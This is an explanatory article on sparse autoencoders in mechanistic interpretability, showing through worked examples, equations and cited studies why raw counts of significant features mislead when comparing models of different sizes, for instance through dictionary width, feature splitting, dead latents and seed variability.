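# Comparing feature counts between models of different sizes: why raw counts of significant features can mislead

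## What is being counted when researchers count significant features?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. It often uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE and may correspond to something the model represents, such as French text or a security flaw in code. Researchers who study how a model represents a particular subject often test every unit for an association with it and report how many pass, usually as a number of features. Some then do the same with a larger model and compare the totals. The meaning of that comparison depends on what goes into each total, much of which comes from the researcher's choices rather than the model.

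### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. Researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is one of the model's activations. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test model, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, which means 768 numbers per token.

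Single numbers in that list seldom have a clear meaning. Most work with SAEs therefore assumes that a model stores a property of the text as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation extends further along that direction when more of the property is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these overlapping directions to represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, where it appeared as the properties became sparser, meaning that each one occurred more rarely.

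*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example in which three properties are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first property is present, at strength *t*, a readout along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the exact strengths. If two properties are present at strength *t*, the same readout returns both at half strength. If all three are equally present, the directions cancel, and the activation is identical to that of a text with none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only when few properties occur together. Because three properties can share two dimensions, the number of properties a model represents cannot be inferred from the size of its residual stream.

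### How a sparse autoencoder works

A method that finds at most one direction per dimension cannot list more properties than there are dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore trained a network with more units than the activation has dimensions and added a penalty that keeps most units at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. We use their version of the equations here.

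Let *x* be one activation and *M* the dictionary size, the number of units available. Each unit is a latent. The encoder computes how active latent *i* is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

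$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the vectors *w* and the offsets *b* to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, \lVert w_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert \,\right]$$

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum after it penalises activity, and the researcher sets the exchange rate λ between the two.

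In a small example, activations have 4 dimensions and the dictionary has 8 latents. Latents 1 to 4 have the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Latents 5 to 8 have the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, the encoder adds an offset of −2 to each latent, and the decoder has no offset. Latent 1 fires on French and latent 5 on legal language, and a token in a French contract produces the activation *x* = (6, 2, 2, 2).

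Multiplying *x* by the eight directions gives 6, 2, 2, 2, 6, 2, 2, 2. Subtracting 2 leaves 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. Only latents 1 and 5 are active, and the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 4 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (6, 2, 2, 2), the original activation. The loss on this token is 8λ, all from the activity penalty. Reconstruction is less accurate for other activations. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) activates only latent 1, at strength 2, and the decoder returns (2, 0, 0, 0), a squared error of 4.

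Real dictionaries are much larger, and a much smaller share of their latents is active. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that typically hundreds of latents are active out of 10,000 to 100,000. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Many newer SAEs control L0 differently, either by keeping only the *k* largest latents (TopK) or by learning a separate firing threshold for each latent (JumpReLU), but the decoder still outputs a weighted sum of directions.

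The equations don't determine the dictionary size, *M*. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same middle layer of the same model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Cunningham and colleagues set dictionary size as a multiple of the activation's dimension, so models with wider activations get larger dictionaries. Two of the models they studied, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, have residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. At a multiple of 2, the smaller model gets 1,024 latents and the larger one gets 2,048, twice as many before any are tested.

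### How the count is made

Researchers usually start with two sets of text that differ in the property they want to study. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents associated with failure at a task. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small completed 239 of 300 prompts correctly and 61 wrongly, and these became the two sets.

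Researchers then run every text through the model and record each latent's activation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a public SAE with 24,576 latents at layer 8. A latent has a value at every token, but the test needs one value per text, so they averaged over the last three tokens of each prompt. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the maximum over all tokens, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the percentage of documents in which the latent fires at least once. The choice matters for a latent that fires strongly on one early word and nowhere else, because that activation sets the maximum but is left out of an average over the last three tokens.

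Each latent in the GPT-2 study had 61 values from failures and 239 from successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the two means with Welch's *t*-test, which allows the groups to differ in spread, and used a stricter significance threshold because they were running 24,576 tests. They then counted the latents that passed, which came to 146.

In general form, the raw count is

$$N = \sum_{\ell \in L}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M_\ell} \mathbf{1}\left[\, p_{\ell,i} < \alpha \,\right]$$

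Here *L* is the set of layers examined, and *M*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the dictionary size at layer ℓ. The *p*-value *p*<sub>ℓ,i</sub> is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the latent behaved the same way on both kinds of text, after any correction for multiple testing. The threshold is α, and the bracketed indicator equals 1 when the test passes and 0 when it fails. In the GPT-2 study, *L* contains one layer, *M* is 24,576 and *N* is 146.

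The *p*-values are computed from the model's activations. The researcher chooses the layers, the dictionary size at each layer, which texts to use and how many, how to reduce each text to one number, the test, and the threshold. By choosing the dictionary sizes, the researcher also sets the maximum possible *N*, which is their sum.

In the GPT-2 study, changing the criterion alone changes the total substantially. Besides the *t*-test, Moghadasi and Ghaderi computed Cohen's *d* for each latent, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They found 209 latents with a *d* above 0.5 in either direction and 105 above 0.8. The same 300 prompts, run through the same model and dictionary, therefore yield 105, 146 or 209 "failure features". Ma and colleagues rank latents by *d* and keep the top 100, which is a sensible way to choose candidates for closer study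 but gives a total of 100 for any model. Because an SAE can split one behaviour across several narrow latents (feature splitting), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, group latents that fire together and test the groups, so a count of their significant results would be a count of groups.

### Represented properties, latents and significant latents

In a phrase like "the model has 146 failure features", "features" can mean the properties that the model represents (*G* of them), the latents in the dictionary (*M*), or the latents that passed the test (*N*). The researcher chooses *M* and measures *N*. Nobody knows *G*, and the formula for *N* does not include it.

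Researchers recognized early on that the units an SAE learns may not match the model's own features. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished unknown "network features" from learned "dictionary features", and hoped to find a dictionary feature for each network feature. Templeton and colleagues simply called the units of their SAE "features", as much of the field does. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because the method has not yet established whether the units match the model's features.

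Researchers have not settled whether *G* has a definite value. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain both finer-grained versions of latents from smaller ones and entirely new latents, so it is hard to say how fine-grained a complete list of properties would be. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that basic features do exist and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent. Their tests cover two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. If they are right, a large dictionary is a better guide to *G* than a small one, though *M* is still a number the researcher chooses.

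*N* and *G* can also differ within a single dictionary, as with the strongest latent in the GPT-2 study. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes (*d* = 2.93). An automatic labelling tool had described it as a latent for cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects that changed hands in the prompts was "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase, against 19 of the other 255, so the latent was responding to the word "keys". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi set it to zero on those 45 prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

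The same word may account for a good part of the total. Based on the figures above, a latent that fired at one fixed strength on the 45 "keys" prompts and on nothing else would have a *d* of about 2.9. The ten strongest latents in the study have values between 2.66 and 2.93. We would expect this if all ten responded to the word, though it doesn't prove that they do. If they do, the count includes ten features that reflect a single accident of the prompt set.

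Ma and colleagues encountered the problem on a larger scale. They took latents that separate reasoning text from other text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contains no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents activated. They then tested the remaining candidates against counterexamples written by a language model, and found none that met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, since a latent must still activate when the reasoning is paraphrased and must not activate on stock phrases such as "therefore". Still, a raw count of "reasoning features" would have included every one of these latents.

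The information in significant latents can also be found without an SAE. A simple classifier using the raw 768 numbers at layer 8 separated GPT-2's failures from its successes with a score of 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the 100 strongest latents scored 0.927. The information was already in the activation, and a different dictionary could have spread it over 20 significant latents or 500 without changing the model. On Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for claims about features, a significant latent alone supports only the lowest level, that the activation carries some statistical trace of the difference between the two sets of text. The claim that a latent identifies the direction the model uses is stronger and needs other evidence.

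When comparing two models, it is easy to slide from *N* to *G* and conclude that the larger model represents the matter more richly because it has more significant features. Paired counts are easy to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, gives counts of language-specific features for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. *ScopeSAE* (2026) comes closer to drawing this inference. It counts interpretable features, a related measure, and finds that the number "scales meaningfully with model size", from 433 in a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 14,022 in one of 8 billion. Dictionary size may not fully explain this 32-fold rise, since it grew less than fivefold, from 7,168 latents to 32,768. But the number of latents active per token also rose from 32 to 128, the range of layers widened from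 13 to 17, and the two models come from different families.

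## How does dictionary size change the count?

Researchers can isolate the effect of dictionary size, or width, by varying it while keeping the model, layer and training text fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty.

| Dictionary size | Active latents per token (L0) | Reconstruction error (mean squared) |
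|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 25% more are active on a typical token. The average latent therefore fires on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest.

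Reconstruction improves with width, though the gains shrink. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites earlier work, including Gao and colleagues (2024), which found that an SAE's loss falls as a power law in the number of latents. Under a pure power law, every doubling of width would cut the error by the same percentage. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the first doubling cut it by 18% and the last by 6%. Some of the error may be impossible to remove at any width, or the wider dictionaries may have needed more than their 300 million tokens of training.

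### Splitting, absorption and merging

Some of the extra latents come from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in GPT-2 small. The 768-latent dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has seven that each fire on a single day and three that fire on several days. A count of weekday features could therefore rise from 1 to 10 without any change in GPT-2.

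The activity penalty in the SAE's loss encourages splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as separate properties. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, training can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one needs to be active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The nine latents carry no more information than the six, but a search for latents related to blue now finds three instead of one.

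Under this kind of penalty, splitting can continue as long as latents are available. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that in a wide enough dictionary, giving every data point its own latent is among the best possible solutions. But the shape of the data can stop splitting earlier. For points arranged in a cross, the paper finds that an optimal dictionary uses only four latents, one per arm, even when 30 are available.

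In feature absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to fire where a more specific latent fires instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics latent that does not fire on algebra because an algebra latent is active there. If the algebra latent's direction includes the mathematics direction, the algebra latent alone can produce the same reconstruction as both latents together, with a lower sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues cite average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

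Peng and colleagues tracked these effects in an embedding model, using latents for the prefix "a" and the longer prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 512 latents, a single latent fired on 88% to 100% of the examples of each longer prefix. With 2,048 latents, its closest counterpart still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24% to 39% of the others, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on 93% to 100% of each group, and all four longer prefixes also had their own latents. The number of latents for these prefixes went from one to four to five. The general latent's temporary decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest, so dictionary size was not the only cause.

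Small dictionaries can also merge properties that tend to occur together into one latent, an effect researchers call hedging. Peng and colleagues found what looks like an example in a 4,096-latent dictionary, where one latent fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Their 131,072-latent dictionary has separate latents for these. A small dictionary can give a low count because it combines several properties, even if the model represents them separately.

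### Which latents are new?

To separate new information from finer versions of old latents, Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching. They took each latent *i* in a larger dictionary and compared its decoder direction with every direction in a smaller one. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and they kept the highest value:

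$$s_i = \max_j \frac{w_i^{\mathrm{large}} \cdot w_j^{\mathrm{small}}}{\lVert w_i^{\mathrm{large}} \rVert\, \lVert w_j^{\mathrm{small}} \rVert}$$

They then added the latent's contribution to the smaller SAE's output and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, and the combined SAE now adds it twice.

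In the GPT-2 dictionaries, latents with a similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error, and latents above 0.7 mostly increased it. Testing every combination of latents was impractical, so Leask and colleagues used 0.7 as the threshold, calling latents below it novel latents and latents above it reconstruction latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the 768-latent one. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose, but only from 2.23 to 2.52.

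The other 879 latents resembled at least one of the 768 in the smaller dictionary. To use these in the smaller SAE, Leask and colleagues had to swap them in for the latents they resembled. They linked latents across the two dictionaries that had a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. By alternating between adding novel latents and swapping groups, they could go gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding latents raised L0, while swapping groups lowered it on average, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

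Random variation between training runs explains little of the 43%, since at the same threshold 94% of latents have a counterpart in another dictionary of equal size. Leask and colleagues also checked that the pattern was not specific to GPT-2, using two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They again found both kinds of latent when they compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but the best threshold was 0.4.

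The number of novel latents is hard to use as a corrected feature count because the similarity threshold differs between models. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma. The 2024 version of the work calls the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. It reports that about 35% of latents are novel in general, a lower share than in the pair of dictionaries it examines most closely.

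Leask and colleagues then asked whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case 49,152 of them. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

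In a test of whether such decompositions were meaningful, a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also had directions similar to those in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of properties that a much smaller one already contains.

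However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something the list above leaves out. Even a complete decomposition would not show whether GPT-2 uses Einstein as a single unit in its computation.

### Dead latents and missed cases

Some latents in a wide dictionary never fire. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) classed a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in width produced about an 11-fold increase in live latents.

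Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents, but the problem persists, at least outside language models. *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports a substantially higher share of dead latents in wider dictionaries for a model that analyses medical images. The count also depends on how "dead" is defined, because a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 10 million. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so larger dictionaries should contain some latents of this kind.

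A dead latent can't pass a test of association, so it adds nothing to the raw count. But it lowers the percentage of latents that pass, and it can make the significance threshold stricter if the researcher corrects for every latent in the dictionary. An entropy-based effective number of features accounts for how much each latent is used, so it doesn't need a sharp division between live and dead latents.

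Live latents can still fail to fire on many of the cases they appear to represent. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. To estimate it, Tian and colleagues collected 15 activating passages for each latent, asked a language model to write 10 new passages of the same kind, and calculated the fraction of new passages on which the latent fired.

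In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million, so the share of new passages that the average latent missed rose from about 7% to about 14%. Tian and colleagues also found that wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity across seven types of SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. At a given width, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

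The low scores don't seem to come from badly written passages. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. But Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, because these latents fired too rarely to supply 15 passages or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The averages therefore describe the more common and simpler latents in each dictionary, and don't show how sensitive the rest are. Lower sensitivity weakens a latent's association with its subject, which can keep the latent out of a count of significant features.

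### One feature spread over many latents

Some properties take up more than one direction in a model's activations. For example, GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a loop, which takes at least two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such properties feature manifolds, and studied what happens when an SAE has extra latents to use on them. In their simplest experiment, the data were points on a circle. With 4 latents, each one fired on a broad arc of the circle. With 8 and then 24, the arcs became shorter and the loss continued to fall slightly. They call this tiling. The circle is still one feature, but counting latents would give 4, 8 or 24.

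To see how much this could matter in a full dictionary, they treated training as a problem of dividing *M* latents among many features. Feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*<sub>i</sub>, and assigning it *n*<sub>i</sub> latents leaves a loss of *L*(*n*<sub>i</sub>) each time it occurs. The best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = M$$

If every feature needs exactly one latent, the solution is to cover the *M* most frequent features. Width then equals the number of features found. With manifolds, more latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a feature that the dictionary already covers. Michaud and colleagues assumed that frequencies fall as *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, where *i* is a feature's rank, and that loss falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. The number of features with at least one latent, *D*, then grows as

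$$D \propto \begin{cases} M & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\ M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

When β is large, extra latents for the same feature soon stop helping and training uses them for new features, but a small β makes it worthwhile to keep adding latents for common features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about five times as many features. One frequent manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with a single manifold among ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

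Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Extensive tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few in Gemma Scope. In one dictionary they checked, every latent with a very close neighbour had one that was dead. Their analysis shows how a dictionary could grow without representing many more features, but it is still unknown whether this happens on a large scale in language models.

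One possible remedy is to assign latents to a multidimensional feature in groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this on artificial data with known features. Each 16-dimensional feature took an average of 1.2 groups with 16 latents per group, and 2.1 with 8 per group. Counting groups comes closer to the true number of features here, but the researcher still has to choose a group size.

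### Does a true number of features exist?

Leask and colleagues doubt that researchers could find a fixed list of features by increasing dictionary width until the count stopped rising. They define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and composed of units that can't be divided further. Their novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAE suggests that many latents in large ones are divisible. They conclude that no single width gives a canonical set, though they leave open whether such a set exists. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task, but this is not straightforward because the effect of width on accuracy differed between datasets when they used single latents to classify text.

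Peng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic features" from one fixed list. They prove that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, a shorter list that reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also derive a "recovery principle", that a well-trained dictionary of size *m* should recover a feature if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common. Every larger dictionary should therefore also recover the features that a small one recovers.

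One study tested the effect of dictionary size using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. The study also looked for general and specific properties in hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level, recovery of these properties was on average best in the two widest dictionaries.

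These findings are compatible with much of what Leask and colleagues found, since a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's latents and also contain many new ones. The disagreement is mainly about latents that combine several properties, which Peng and colleagues attribute to dictionaries with too few latents, or too few active at once. As evidence, they report that the median similarity between latents for different prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. Their widest dictionaries used 128 active latents per text, while the GPT-2 dictionaries averaged about 44 or fewer per token. Allowing more active latents in wide GPT-2 dictionaries would help show whether the combinations disappear there too.

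Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't provide a usable total, because its guarantee covers a smaller share of the dictionary as width grows. For example, if feature frequency falls with the square of rank, quadrupling the width only doubles the number of features the theory guarantees. Simulated dictionaries recovered many more, but Peng and colleagues did not find where the list of features ends. They found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in one 131,072-latent dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A count of food features would depend on how far down such chains the dictionary goes, and would include both general and specific latents.

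An SAE can also fail to find the right features even when a definite list exists. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an experiment with artificial data built from a known list of features. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered the full list, although their reconstructions were almost perfect. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the underlying features.

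### Matching dictionaries between models

Researchers can match the dictionaries of a small and a large model in at least three ways. They can use the same width for both, the same ratio of width to residual-stream dimension, or whatever widths give equally good reconstruction. These rules can lead to very different dictionaries. For example, one of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied has 16,384 latents and was trained on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, would need 16,384 latents to match that SAE's width but about 5,461 to match its ratio.

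| What is equal | Dictionary size needed for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 |
| Ratio of width to dimension | about 5,460 |
| Squared reconstruction error | between 3,072 and 6,144 |
| Share of the model's performance preserved | more than 98,304 |

The last two rows both describe equal reconstruction quality, using different measures. Squared error depends on the scale of a model's activations, so it is a poor way to compare different models. The other measure is how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's output replaces the activations. Replacing the activations with zeros scores 0, and leaving them unchanged scores 1. The Gemma dictionary scores 0.983, and GPT-2's largest dictionary scores 0.980. Differences in SAE type, training and layer probably account for some of this gap, so the table doesn't show what width GPT-2 needs in general. It does show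 that the choice of rule can change the number of latents available for testing by a factor of more than 16.

Dictionaries of equal width give both models the same maximum count. But if the larger model represents more properties, its dictionary will cover a smaller share of them and may merge more of them. An equal ratio of dictionary size to residual stream width gives the wider model more latents to test, so its count may be higher even if both models represent the subject equally well. Equal reconstruction quality comes closest to equal coverage, but whether the quality is equal depends on the measure used, and equal quality does not ensure that either dictionary has found its model's own features.

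Dictionary size can also affect the percentage of latents that pass. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found a lower pass rate in Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents, than in Gemma-2-9B, with 16,384, and suggests dictionary size as a possible explanation. If 1,000 latents passed in each model, the rates would be 3.1% for Llama and 6.1% for Gemma. Feature splitting could lower the rate further by dividing one strong signal among several latents that each score too low to pass.

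A more informative comparison would count significant latents in both models at several widths. If the larger model has more of them under all three matching rules, dictionary size probably doesn't explain the difference. If the ranking depends on the rule, we can't conclude from the counts which model represents the subject more richly.

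## Would a second dictionary for the same model give the same count?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same model and text produce different dictionaries. The differences were small for the GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiments, but studies of other models and other types of SAE have found much less agreement between runs.

### Sharing between random seeds

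Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

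The share of latents in common was 42% for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. An earlier write-up from the same research group, EleutherAI, gave 53% for Pythia under the same definition, so the exact percentage seems to depend on details of the experiment.

Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest partner in a second dictionary has a similarity of 0.10 and fires on characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A count of latents for legal citations could include the citation latent after one training run but not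 after another.

These percentages describe which latents recur, but the total could stay the same even if most of the latents changed. Suppose 146 latents are significant, as in the GPT-2 study of task failure, and 42% of them (about 61) recur in every run while new ones replace the other 85. If those 85 appear and disappear independently, the total would typically vary by about √85, or 9, between runs. At 30% sharing, it would vary by about 10. But if latents appear and disappear in groups of five, because one run splits a feature and another doesn't, the variation at 42% sharing rises to about 5 × √17, or 21. The share of latents that recur therefore doesn't tell us how much the count varies, so researchers have to train more dictionaries and count the significant latents in each.

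Paulo and Belrose also found more sharing in smaller models and in narrower dictionaries, which would complicate a comparison between model sizes. If 1,000 latents were significant in each of two models, and a researcher kept only those that recur in a second run, sharing rates of 42% for the small model and 30% for the large one would leave 420 and 300 latents. The large model would appear to have fewer features only because its dictionary was less reproducible. Part of the difference in sharing rates may come from width, since the Llama dictionary was four times as wide as the Pythia one.

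### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces some of the disagreement between seeds to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many models produce at a few token positions. Early layers write these values, and later layers attend to the affected tokens by default. The values are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

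A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they fire, so it can reconstruct this direction equally well in many ways. Take the activation (10, 0, 0), where the first coordinate is PC1. One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) can reproduce it at strength 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also reproduce it, each at strength 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the similarity between a latent from one pair and a latent from the other is only 0.36, so none would count as shared.

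Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run. Tiles affect rankings of importance much more than they affect counts. Researchers often compute importance by setting one latent to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In the example, removing the first latent of a pair leaves (5, −6.67, 0), which adds an error in a direction unrelated to PC1, so tiles tend to rank near the top.

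As a remedy, Delisle and Tan tested a bypass. They removed the PC1 component from each activation, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back to the SAE's output. The table gives results without and with the bypass. In it, a live latent fires on at least about one token in 1,000, and a shared latent has a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that of some latent in another run.

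| Model | Dictionary size | Live latents | Share of live latents shared | Share of 50 most important shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 2,962 → 3,070 | 47% → 44% | 6% → 73% |
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 2,016 → 2,035 | 47% → 46% | 48% → 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 3,046 → 3,066 | 49% → 47% | 13% → 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 6,552 → 7,223 | 63% → 59% | 6% → 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 9,107 → 10,209 | 62% → 61% | 4% → 96% |
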